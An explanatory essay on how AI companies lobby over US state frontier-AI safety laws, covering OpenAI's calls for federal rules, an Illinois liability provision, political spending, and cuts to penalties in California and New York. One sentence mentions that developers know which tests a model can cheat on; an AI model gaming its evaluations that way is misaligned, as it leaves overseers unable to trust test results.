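On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. A national law could raise standards in every state, or it could replace three state laws with weaker rules. Such a call means little until the company explains what the law should contain and whether states could set stricter rules.

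In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked California's governor to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU code or reached a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies from proving the same thing twice, and it would also have let them satisfy state law through a voluntary agreement.

A bill introduced in Illinois in February 2026 contained a similar provision but offered developers a much larger reward. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would exempt a developer from liability for critical harms it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer bound by the EU's safety requirements, or by a suitable federal agreement, would count as having met the publication condition. If careless testing led to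 a disaster, the victims might then have no claim against a company that had published the right documents. This shows how a duty to publish could become a shield from liability, though the resemblance to OpenAI's letter does not show who wrote the bill.

Meta has opposed new rules more openly. Besides refusing the EU code, it set up political committees in 2025 to support state candidates who favour lighter regulation of AI. Another committee, Leading the Future, started that August with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an opposing group that supports AI safeguards.

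Twenty million dollars is about twice what Microsoft spent in a year on all federal lobbying. Election spending can also influence legislators it doesn't target, because a politician who sees a colleague attacked over an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one.

### Do large companies want strong rules or weak ones?

Critics make two opposite charges. One is that large companies favour regulation because it hurts smaller rivals, which is a form of regulatory capture. If a framework, its reports and an audit cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer that has just reached $500 million, but less than 0.002% for a company with $300 billion.

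Microsoft's licensing proposal fits this charge fairly well. A licence would have hindered any new company that wanted to train a highly capable model, and a rule that favoured licensed data centres could have sent business to Microsoft, which runs many of them. The laws that states passed fit it less well, because they exempt companies below the revenue threshold from the framework, and the main penalties in California and New York apply only to large developers. A start-up that grows past $500 million takes on the same duties as Microsoft, but by then it can probably afford them.

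The other charge is that companies weaken rules that would apply to them. California legislators cut the maximum penalty in their bill from $10 million to $1 million. They also limited some kinds of critical incident to those that cause actual harm, kept assessments of internal models from the public, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, a requirement Illinois has now adopted.

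New York made similar cuts. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalties fell by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million, down from $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million, down from $30 million. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law dropped that ban, which was the provision closest to the Seoul pause clause.

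Andrews attributes New York's changes to a conflict between industry pressure and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a different reason from Hochul, that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Both accounts may be true. "Unreasonable risk" is hard to apply when nobody agrees on how to measure the risk, but that vagueness does not explain the 90% cut in the fine.

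Companies reply that they supply knowledge legislators lack, which is partly right. Developers know which tests a model can cheat on, how long a proper evaluation takes, and which details would help an attacker if published. The state laws would probably have been worse without the companies' frameworks to build on. This defence is strongest for technical definitions and weakest for penalties, because knowing how to train a model does not qualify anyone to decide how severe its developer's punishment should be.

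For the state laws, there is better evidence that the rules became weaker than that they were designed to exclude competitors, but it does not show which companies were responsible. Legislators may have cut the fines because of a company's letter, a trade group's campaign, a governor's veto threat, or their own doubts.

Companies' letters and suggested amendments, published clause by clause, would be better evidence of why they lobby than spending totals. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for lower revenue thresholds or expensive licences. One that wanted to protect itself would ask for smaller fines, narrower definitions and later dates. A company that mainly offered expertise would sometimes propose changes that made its own duties harder to avoid, such as a more exact definition of a reportable incident.

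Events after a law takes effect are also useful evidence. The first charge becomes more convincing if small developers merge or stop training large models because of the cost of compliance. The second charge becomes more convincing if companies rewrite their frameworks in vaguer language and no state ever collects a fine. The Illinois audit will be a good test because large developers have until January 2028 to comply, and before then they can ask legislators to extend the audit to smaller competitors, make the auditor examine the thresholds themselves, or drop the audit.
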